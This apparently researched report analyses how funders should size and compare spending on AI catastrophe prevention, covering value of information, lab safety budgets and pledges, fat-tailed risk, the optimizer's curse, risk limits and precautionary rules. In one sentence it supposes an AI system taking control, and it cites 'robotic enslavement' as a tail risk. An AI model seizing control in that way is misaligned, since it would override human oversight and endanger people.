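B and K are a project's benefit and cost in units of utility. If people would give up a share w of consumption to avert a catastrophe, and averting it costs a share τ, then B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and is the same as θ in Growiec and Prettner's model. In one example, η is 3, the first project is worth 60% of consumption, and the second is worth 20% and costs 10%. The second project is worth twice its cost when considered alone. But B1 is 5.25, so adding the second project to the first is worthwhile only if B2/K2 is above 1 + B1, or 6.25, and it is 2.4.

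Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then considering the rest can also lead to the wrong plan. In an example from Martin and Pindyck with three catastrophes, society should avert the first if it can avert only one, but the best plan is to avert the second and third and leave the first. To find the best plan, an analyst may have to compare every combination of projects, and five projects have 32 combinations.

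Many small projects can together create the same problem. Suppose society faces many independent catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Society should avert only 17 of them if η is 2, and only six if η is 4.

None of this matters much for the $1 billion programme, which costs about 0.001% of annual world output. Even Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package is only about 0.14% of US GDP a year over the decade. But Jones's baseline budget is 15.8% of GDP for AI alone. If an analyst made the same calculation for engineered pandemics and nuclear war and added the three budgets, the total would almost certainly be too high.

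Considering AI in isolation can also understate the benefit of averting an AI catastrophe. In the two-catastrophe case, people would give up 40% of consumption to avert one catastrophe while the other remains a threat, but only 33% if the other didn't exist. When η is above 1, greater background risk raises the value of removing any single danger, because people expect to be poorer and so place more value on what they have.

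These examples measure a catastrophe by the consumption it destroys, but extinction works differently. Suppose two unrelated risks each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, so the chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one risk raises that chance by 25 percentage points, and then removing the other raises it by another 50. Removing either risk makes removing the other more valuable, so two projects that aren't worth their cost individually could be worth doing together. If the two risks were 1% each, this effect would be negligible.

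### Paying to find out what p is

The budget can also fund research into the probability itself. This research can lead the funder to a better decision, though it doesn't prevent any deaths directly. The expected value of information is the average result when the funder decides after seeing the information, minus the average result of the best decision the funder could make without it.

Suppose a funder thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. It can spend $1 billion on the catastrophe programme or on a hundred programmes like A, each for a different harm and each averting 2,000 DALYs. The table gives the DALYs averted:

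| | p = 0.1% | p = 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe programme | 3,280 | 328,000 | 165,640 |
| A hundred programmes like A | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Best choice once p is known | 200,000 | 328,000 | 264,000 |

Without more information, the funder should choose the hundred programmes. If it could learn p first, it would switch to the catastrophe programme half the time and avert 264,000 DALYs on average. The information is therefore worth 64,000 DALYs. The funder could pay up to about $240 million of its $1 billion to learn p, because spending the remaining $760 million on the better option would still avert about 200,000 DALYs on average.

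No study could settle the question, but suppose one points to the correct value of p 80% of the time. If it points to 10%, the catastrophe programme averts 263,000 DALYs on average and becomes the better choice. If it points to 0.1%, the funder stays with the hundred programmes. The gain is about 31,500 DALYs, roughly half the gain from a perfect answer, so the study is worth up to about $136 million. A study that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because the funder would make the same choice whatever the result.

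Forecasting studies presumably cost far less than $136 million, but probably no existing study is this informative about p. The laboratory trial with novices lowered the median forecast of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%, which would change few funding decisions. Research also takes time. If the hazard is the same every year, waiting two years for the answer loses a fifth of the catastrophe programme's benefit, which halves the value of even a perfect answer.

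The value of knowing p also depends on the funder's threshold. A government that would pay $355,000 per life-year would fund the catastrophe programme at either estimate of p, and a donor who can save a life for $5,000 would reject it at both, so at least for this decision, neither should pay to find out which estimate is right. The information is most useful to a funder whose break-even probability lies between the two estimates.

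For some decisions, p may not be the most useful thing to learn about. Gan compares thirteen assumptions about how safety research works, for a regulator who must fix the shares of computing power in advance. The regulator chooses shares that limit the worst possible mistake, measured as the extra probability of catastrophe compared with an informed choice. If the chips that capability research no longer needs can all serve customers, the worst mistake is 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it, but learning whether safety research also speeds up capabilities would cut it to zero, because that determines how much safety work the regulator can allow. Gan assumes the answer is free and perfectly reliable, so the result shows which question to investigate first but not how much to spend on it.

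### How organisations set their budgets

AI safety budgets rarely come from calculations like these. Governments have mostly announced round sums. The British government committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. These were starting budgets, so they are a poor guide to current government spending.

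Philanthropic money is growing, but much of it is for purposes other than preventing catastrophes. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised to give away $1 billion within a year. The money is for health and life science research, and for reducing the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health. The foundation had already committed $25 billion to similar causes, without setting a date for spending it. The $1 billion is the same size as the catastrophe programme, and about ten times what Impatient_Longtermist estimated the world spent on AI safety in 2024. It is unclear how much of it will go towards preventing catastrophes.

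The most detailed figures for developers come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers one week in July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development that week went to safety work, such as alignment and testing. Of the computing power that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

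The 6% comes to very roughly $390 million of computing power for safety work in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in that period, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The estimate assumes that all the computing power that didn't serve paying customers (at least 73% by cost) went to research and development, and that the July week was typical. It is probably too high, since free users and internal use took some of that computing power, but it also leaves out salaries.

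Anthropic hasn't published how much it spends on safety research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* describes a draft of its investor prospectus that omitted the figure. In the draft, the company called the returns on its safety investments unclear and acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. A company that doesn't know what its safety spending achieves can't divide its budget so that the last dollar in each area does equal good.

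### Promises of a fixed share

Two well-known proposals set a percentage instead. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence over the next four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received close to the promised share.

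The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Once the company's computing power had quadrupled, a fifth of the original amount would have been 5% of the total. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that new safety monitoring would add about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That 20% is for monitoring models as they work, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research.

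In the second proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a group of AI researchers and other academics led by Yoshua Bengio called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, although it is a share of computing power rather than of a whole budget.

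A fixed share for safety is easy to announce and, in principle, to check. It can also protect safety work from a manager who needs more chips for the next product. But the best share depends on how much risk the last dollar removes, which changes over time. In Gan's model, the best customer-funded plan spends a third on safety only at the start, then falls back to 5%.

The share a developer spends on safety may be hard to verify, since developers have a reason to label other work as safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every use of their chips and publish the totals. In their illustration, capability research takes 66% of computing power without an agreement to slow down and 20% with one. They think simple logging would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%, even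 if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size would matter little when measuring a fall from 66% to 20%, but a safety share as small as Anthropic's could fall entirely within it.

None of these pledges, proposals or budgets appears to be based on a published cost-effectiveness calculation. The clearest exception among the funders discussed so far is Rethink Priorities' fund for donors. Its step-by-step allocation is close to the equal-marginal rule, but it still has to assume how much a grant reduces extinction risk.

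## Where the method becomes unreliable, and the decision rules used instead

Expected harm is an average of possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For an AI catastrophe, most of that average can come from a scenario with almost no evidence behind it. A funder who compares programmes this way may choose one that looks best only because the errors in its estimate favour it most. Some organisations that manage dangerous technologies use other decision rules, although most of those rules need the same disputed numbers at some point.

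### When the least certain scenario sets the average

The running example has a single death toll, 82 million. A fuller analysis would include smaller and larger catastrophes and add up their expected deaths. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the death toll makes a catastrophe five times less likely (the probabilities are invented):

| Deaths | Probability within ten years | Expected deaths |
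|---|---|---|
| 82,000 | 5% | 4,100 |
| 820,000 | 1% | 8,200 |
| 8.2 million | 0.2% | 16,400 |
| 82 million | 0.04% | 32,800 |
| 820 million | 0.008% | 65,600 |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 0.0016% | 131,200 |

The total is 258,300 expected deaths, and extinction accounts for just over half of it. If the probability of extinction were 0.016% instead of 0.0016%, the total would be about 1.4 million, and nobody could tell from existing evidence which probability is right. Doubling the probability in the first row would add less than 2% to the total. An analyst could therefore study the smaller catastrophes for years without making the total much more accurate.

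The result depends on the assumption that each tenfold increase in severity makes a catastrophe five times less likely. If it made one twenty times less likely, extinction would contribute less than 2% of the total. But nobody can work out the right factor by counting small incidents.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) analyzes an extreme case of this problem. Suppose future growth in consumption follows a bell curve. If people knew how wide the curve was, extreme losses would be so improbable that they would barely affect the average. But people have to estimate the width from limited observations, and the true width may be larger than their estimate. Allowing for this produces a fat tail, meaning the probability of an extreme loss falls slowly as the loss grows. An extra unit of consumption also becomes more valuable as people get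 closer to having nothing.

For large enough disasters, the value of extra consumption grows faster than the probability of the disaster shrinks. If the probability of a disaster of size s falls as 1/s^5 and this value rises as e^s, their product is about 0.2 at s = 10, 150 at s = 20 and 2.3 billion at s = 40. The average value of extra consumption is then infinite, however many observations people have, so they should be willing to give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the future. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

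Assuming a worst possible outcome removes the infinity. Weitzman does this by setting a minimum level of consumption, derived from the value of a life. If a life is worth 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and if it is worth 1,000 times, about 0.1%. The average is then finite, but it can be very large, and it depends on a minimum that nobody knows. Ignoring everything beyond some point in the tail has the same weakness. Weitzman thinks the only legitimate way to avoid the problem is to have good reason to believe that the total damage is limited.

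An analysis that counts only people now alive has such a limit, because at most 8.2 billion people can die. Expected deaths therefore can't be infinite, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the running example. The milder problem in the table remains, and gets much worse if the analyst includes future generations. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 10^16 life-years at stake, extinction would account for more than 99.99% of the expected loss in the table.

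### Replies to the dismal theorem

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agrees that extreme outcomes can matter a lot but thinks the theorem needs very strong assumptions. He suggests a test, illustrated by a building code that bans houses within 100 metres of a fault line because of the worst earthquake expected in a century. The analyst recalculates the safe distance for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, then 10,000 years, and so on. If the distance levels off, rare earthquakes matter but the analyst still gets an answer, whereas if it keeps growing, there is no best policy.

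Anyone can run this test on an analysis of AI risk. In the table above, the running total is 4,100, 12,300, 28,700, 61,500, 127,100 and 258,300. It more than doubles with each row and stops growing only because the last row already includes everyone.

One assumption Nordhaus rejects is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, the world should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^−20, and he thinks no society would behave like this.

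He also doubts that the tail is fat enough. He studied falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and concluded that the theorem would apply only if risk aversion (Jones's γ) were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This conclusion looks less secure than he suggests. His formula uses the exponent of a probability density, but the exponents he estimated appear to describe cumulative frequencies, which have an exponent one higher. Correcting for this lowers the requirement from 4 to 3, or to about 2.4 using his estimate for the very worst collapses. Jones uses values of γ up to 3.

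For a funder, Nordhaus's more useful point is that the worst outcomes don't affect the choice between policies if nothing can prevent them, however much they add to the expected loss. An analyst should therefore ask which rows of the table a programme would change. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might make an engineered pandemic less likely but do nothing about an AI system that takes control. Nordhaus concludes that no case of the dismal theorem has turned up so far, but that analysts should keep looking. His candidates include asteroids, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement".

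Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that the value of extra consumption must have some ceiling, and that a fat tail then no longer determines how much to spend. A distribution with a thinner tail can even justify spending more. A 5% chance of losing 82 million people, with no chance of anything worse, means 4.1 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance of extinction means 820,000. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars.

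### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Critics of expected value also object that it can recommend almost anything if the stakes are high enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

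Suppose someone asks a funder for $1 million for a project that they claim has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction. With 10^16 life-years at stake, the project would save 10,000 life-years in expectation, at a cost of $100 each. That is slightly better than the $125 per life-year of the best global health charities. But nobody could distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance from one in a quadrillion, or from zero.

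The usual reply is that estimates of AI risk near 1% are too high to dismiss as tiny probabilities. People insure their homes against less likely events, and safety regulators refuse to accept risks much smaller than 1%.

But the funder is buying a reduction in p, which is much smaller. At p = 1%, the $1 billion programme has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which still isn't absurdly small. Spread over everyone in the world, the programme costs 12 cents per person and lowers each person's risk of dying by one in 10 million, much like buying a cheap safety device. The greater difficulty is that the 0.1% reduction is only an assumption. If the true reduction were a millionth of p, the chance of success would be one in 100 million, and nobody would notice the difference. So the reply is a good defence of taking AI risk seriously but a weaker one of any particular programme.

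Some people would ignore probabilities below a cut-off, such as one in 10,000. Under this rule, a funder's decision can depend on how programmes are grouped. If each of a hundred programmes had a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, the funder would reject them individually but accept them as a package, because their combined chance is about one in 1,000.

Putting a finite value on the loss avoids this problem. If the asteroid in Nordhaus's example would kill 8.2 billion people, and each life is worth $10 million, paying $10 trillion to prevent the collision is worthwhile only if its probability is above about one in 8,200. This requires no separate rule for small probabilities. For a funder who counts 10^16 future life-years, though, the value of the loss is so high that a tiny probability could still justify paying, as in Pascal's mugging.

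### The programme with the highest estimate

Suppose a funder reviews 20 proposals costing $1 billion each, and each would actually remove 0.02% of p. The analyst's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.095%, nearly five times the true effect, even though the analyst isn't biased towards any proposal. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The 0.1% in the running example could easily be an estimate of this kind.

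The remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the analyst would have expected of such a programme before studying it. If both the true effects and the errors follow bell curves, the formula is

corrected effect = typical effect + w × (estimate − typical effect)

w = spread² / (spread² + error²)

Here, spread is the standard deviation of the true effects across programmes, and error is the standard deviation of the mistakes in the estimate. With a typical effect of 0.02% of p, a spread of 0.02 points and an error of 0.04 points, w is 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0016) = 0.2. An estimate of 0.1% then becomes 0.02% + 0.2 × 0.08% = 0.036%. At p = 1%, this raises the cost of the $1 billion programme from $30,500 to $84,700 per DALY. The break-even p at $10 million per life rises from 0.12% to 0.34%.

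The correction can also change the ranking. Suppose a second programme has an estimated effect of 0.06% of p, but better evidence, with an error of 0.01 points. Its w is 0.8 and its corrected effect is 0.052%, so it is now the better choice. An analyst should therefore correct every programme, not just the winner. The social event that the Center for AI Safety modelled at 29,000 research years per $1 million would probably lose most of its lead after correction.

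In other fields, the prior comes from the results of earlier programmes. AI safety has no such results, so the prior is a guess too. If a funder thinks the true effects vary much more, with a spread of 0.08 percentage points, the same 0.1% estimate falls only to 0.084%. A funder can be fairly confident that the estimate for the top programme on a long list should be lowered, but not about how much.

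### Whether to calculate at all

Ziosi and colleagues call cost-benefit analysis "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments", citing IEC 31010, an international standard for risk assessment methods. They add that it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly, both of which are central to AI policy. They don't claim to have found a better method, and note that nobody has properly tested the main alternatives on advanced AI.

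Carpenter and colleagues make a deeper objection, which is that nobody has thought of some of the harms advanced AI could cause, so an analyst can't list them, let alone give each a probability. By contrast, doctors who assess a new drug may not know how often it damages the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. Even so, medicine took more than a century to develop the ability to count a drug's side effects, because doctors first had to agree on definitions, tests and ways of reporting.

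These are strong reasons not to trust a single cost per DALY, but weaker reasons not to calculate one, because the funder has to accept or reject the programme anyway and either decision implies a valuation. A funder who believes that p is 1% and that the programme works as described, but still rejects it, is valuing a death averted at less than $1.2 million. If the same funder pays $5 million per death averted for road barriers, the calculation lets others ask why and argue about the reason, which might be good grounds to expect a smaller effect or less concern for deaths abroad.

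The opposite mistake is to approve every project because it might prevent a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues, in their report for RAND, discuss the argument that preparing too little for AI is worse than preparing too much. They warn that, taken to extremes, it "can justify almost any level of precautionary spending", since each extra safety project can be defended by pointing to a disaster it might prevent. Excessive caution has drawbacks that are easy to miss, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or research that nobody starts. A cost per DALY at least gives the funder a point at which to stop spending.

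### Risk limits

A regulator can set a maximum tolerable risk without first comparing costs and benefits. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For nuclear power in the UK, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

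Between the two nuclear limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The regulator estimates the risk, finds which band it is in, and asks the operator to list further safety measures. The operator must adopt each measure unless it isn't reasonably practicable, which in British practice usually means its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

These limits can be tried on the running example. A catastrophe that kills 1% of people within ten years gives each person a yearly risk of death of about p × 0.01 / 10:

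| p | Each person's yearly risk of death | Band under the UK nuclear limits | Cost per DALY of the $1 billion programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Edge of "broadly acceptable" | $305,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | Reduce if reasonably practicable | $30,500 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | Edge of "unacceptable" | $3,050 |

Both methods support action more strongly as p rises, and they give nearly the same results in the middle band, which starts at 0.1%. At $10 million per life, the programme passes a cost-benefit test if p is above 0.12%. If a cost is grossly disproportionate under ALARP only when it is more than three times the benefit, the programme is required throughout the middle band. The results are close because the regulator uses the same p, risk reduction and value of life, and adds a judgement about what counts as gross disproportion.

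Outside the middle band, the methods differ more. If p is 20%, the programme looks excellent at $1,525 per DALY, but it only lowers p to 19.98%, still far above the upper limit. A regulator would have to demand much more drastic action, such as stopping the activity. A foundation has no power to do that, so the limit doesn't help it decide about the $1 billion. If p is 0.05%, the risk is broadly acceptable and the regulator would ask for nothing more, even if the programme's effect could be achieved for $1 million. That would cost $610 per DALY, so a funder comparing costs would probably buy it.

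The limits also depend on a choice of what to measure. If the regulator applied them to the probability of the catastrophe instead of each person's risk of dying in it, a p of 1% would mean a yearly probability of one in 1,000, ten times the upper limit. Someone must also decide how many developers share the limit. If ten companies were each allowed one in 10,000 a year, the total could be one in 1,000.

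AI developers mostly avoid stating a tolerable probability of harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. A developer can test whether a model has reached such a level, but the test doesn't measure how much risk remains. Some developers instead compare a new model's risk with that of models already available. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, every increase looks small, but the final risk is 2.6 times the original.

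### Robust decisions and regret

Planners use robust decision making for climate and disaster risk. They start with the available options and look for the conditions under which each would fail. To do this, they generate many possible futures by varying the uncertain inputs, decide what counts as an acceptable result, and record where each option falls short. Then they change the options and test them again.

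A small version for the $1 billion programme could combine three values of p (0.1%, 1% and 10%) with three values for the share of p removed (0.01%, 0.1% and 1%). If success means a cost of at most $50,000 per DALY, the programme succeeds in six of the nine combinations and fails when p multiplied by the share removed is below about six in a million. The funder might then redesign the programme, for example by paying in stages. The six successes don't imply a two in three chance of success, because that would treat the nine combinations as equally likely. The result also depends on the funder's choice of combinations and of the $50,000 limit.

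Sarma and colleagues recommend a less formal version: favour actions that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Their examples for governments include technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They would also set triggers for reconsidering the plan, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. This is sensible advice for choosing between projects, but nearly any project can be described as useful in several futures.

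Minimax regret lets a funder choose between options without using probabilities. An option's regret in a given scenario is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been. The funder finds each option's largest regret across scenarios and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Gan's regulator used this rule to divide computing power.

Take the earlier choice between the catastrophe programme, which averts 3,280 or 328,000 DALYs depending on p, and a hundred programmes like A, which avert 200,000. If the funder can buy any fraction of either, the regrets in DALYs are:

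| Option | If p = 0.1% | If p = 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the catastrophe programme | 196,720 | 0 | 196,720 |
| Everything to programmes like A | 0 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| 39% to the catastrophe programme, 61% to programmes like A | 77,500 | 77,500 | 77,500 |

A funder who minimises regret would therefore split the money, whereas one who maximises expected value would favour programmes like A if the two values of p were equally likely. The split averts about 13,500 fewer DALYs on average but protects the funder from a very large mistake in either direction.

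This rule is weak because the most extreme scenario on the list can determine the result. If the funder adds a scenario in which p is 20%, the best share for the catastrophe programme rises from 39% to 70%, even if the funder thinks that scenario is almost impossible. The rule doesn't require probabilities for the scenarios, but deciding which ones are serious enough to include still involves a judgement about probability.

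### Precaution at the lowest cost

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental harm when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

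Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle now extends beyond the environment and obliges governments to regulate AI's risk to human survival. Lawyers disagree about whether the principle requires governments to act or only permits them to. The strongest reading would make developers prove that a system is safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because developers have most of the information, but accept that it doesn't yet have enough international support.

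Here, "cost-effective" means that governments first decide how much protection they want and then look for the cheapest way to get it, without having to show that the benefits exceed the cost. Druzin and colleagues report that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, similarly thinks a large margin of safety makes sense for catastrophes whose probability nobody can determine, provided that regulators choose the least costly means.

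In the running example, the funder would decide that the threat is credible, choose a target such as removing one basis point of risk, and compare ways of reaching it. At p = 1%, reaching that target would take ten programmes like the example's and would cost $10 billion. If another approach could reach it for $2 billion, the funder should choose that approach. But the principle gives no reason to aim for one basis point instead of ten, so it can't replace a threshold when the budget is limited.

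Someone also has to decide when a threat is credible enough to count, because Pascal's mugger could describe an irreversible disaster too. The principle can support opposite decisions when the precaution itself is dangerous. Sunstein has argued that a strong version would forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. If AI could soon prevent 100,000 deaths a year, delaying it would also cause irreversible harm, and the funder would again have to compare the two harms.

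### A checklist for a finished analysis

An analyst can usually fix a mistake in the arithmetic, such as an average of ratios or a loss counted twice. If the result depends on an effect that nobody has measured, fixing the arithmetic won't help much, and the funder should give the analysis less weight. These questions help to find both kinds of problem:

1. Do the probability, the deaths and the time period describe the same event?
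2. What is the evidence for the reduction in risk, and does the programme still pass if the reduction is ten times smaller?
3. Does the estimated effect belong to the next dollar or to the average dollar so far? How much of it would have happened without the money?
4. What is the break-even probability, and which serious forecasters are above and below it?
5. Does the threshold fit the source of the money?
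6. Did the analyst count and discount life-years in the same way for the cost per life-year as for the threshold?
7. Did the analyst average the effects before dividing, instead of averaging the costs per life-year?
8. How does the total change if you remove the worst scenario, or make it ten times more likely?
9. How many programmes did the analyst compare before presenting this one, and did they correct the highest estimate?
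10. Whose lives does the analysis include, and what is the result if it counts only people alive today?
11. Could the programme delay useful AI or increase the risk, and has the analyst subtracted those costs?
12. Which harms have no number, and can a reader see them next to the result?
13. What could the funder observe within two years that would be a reason to stop paying?
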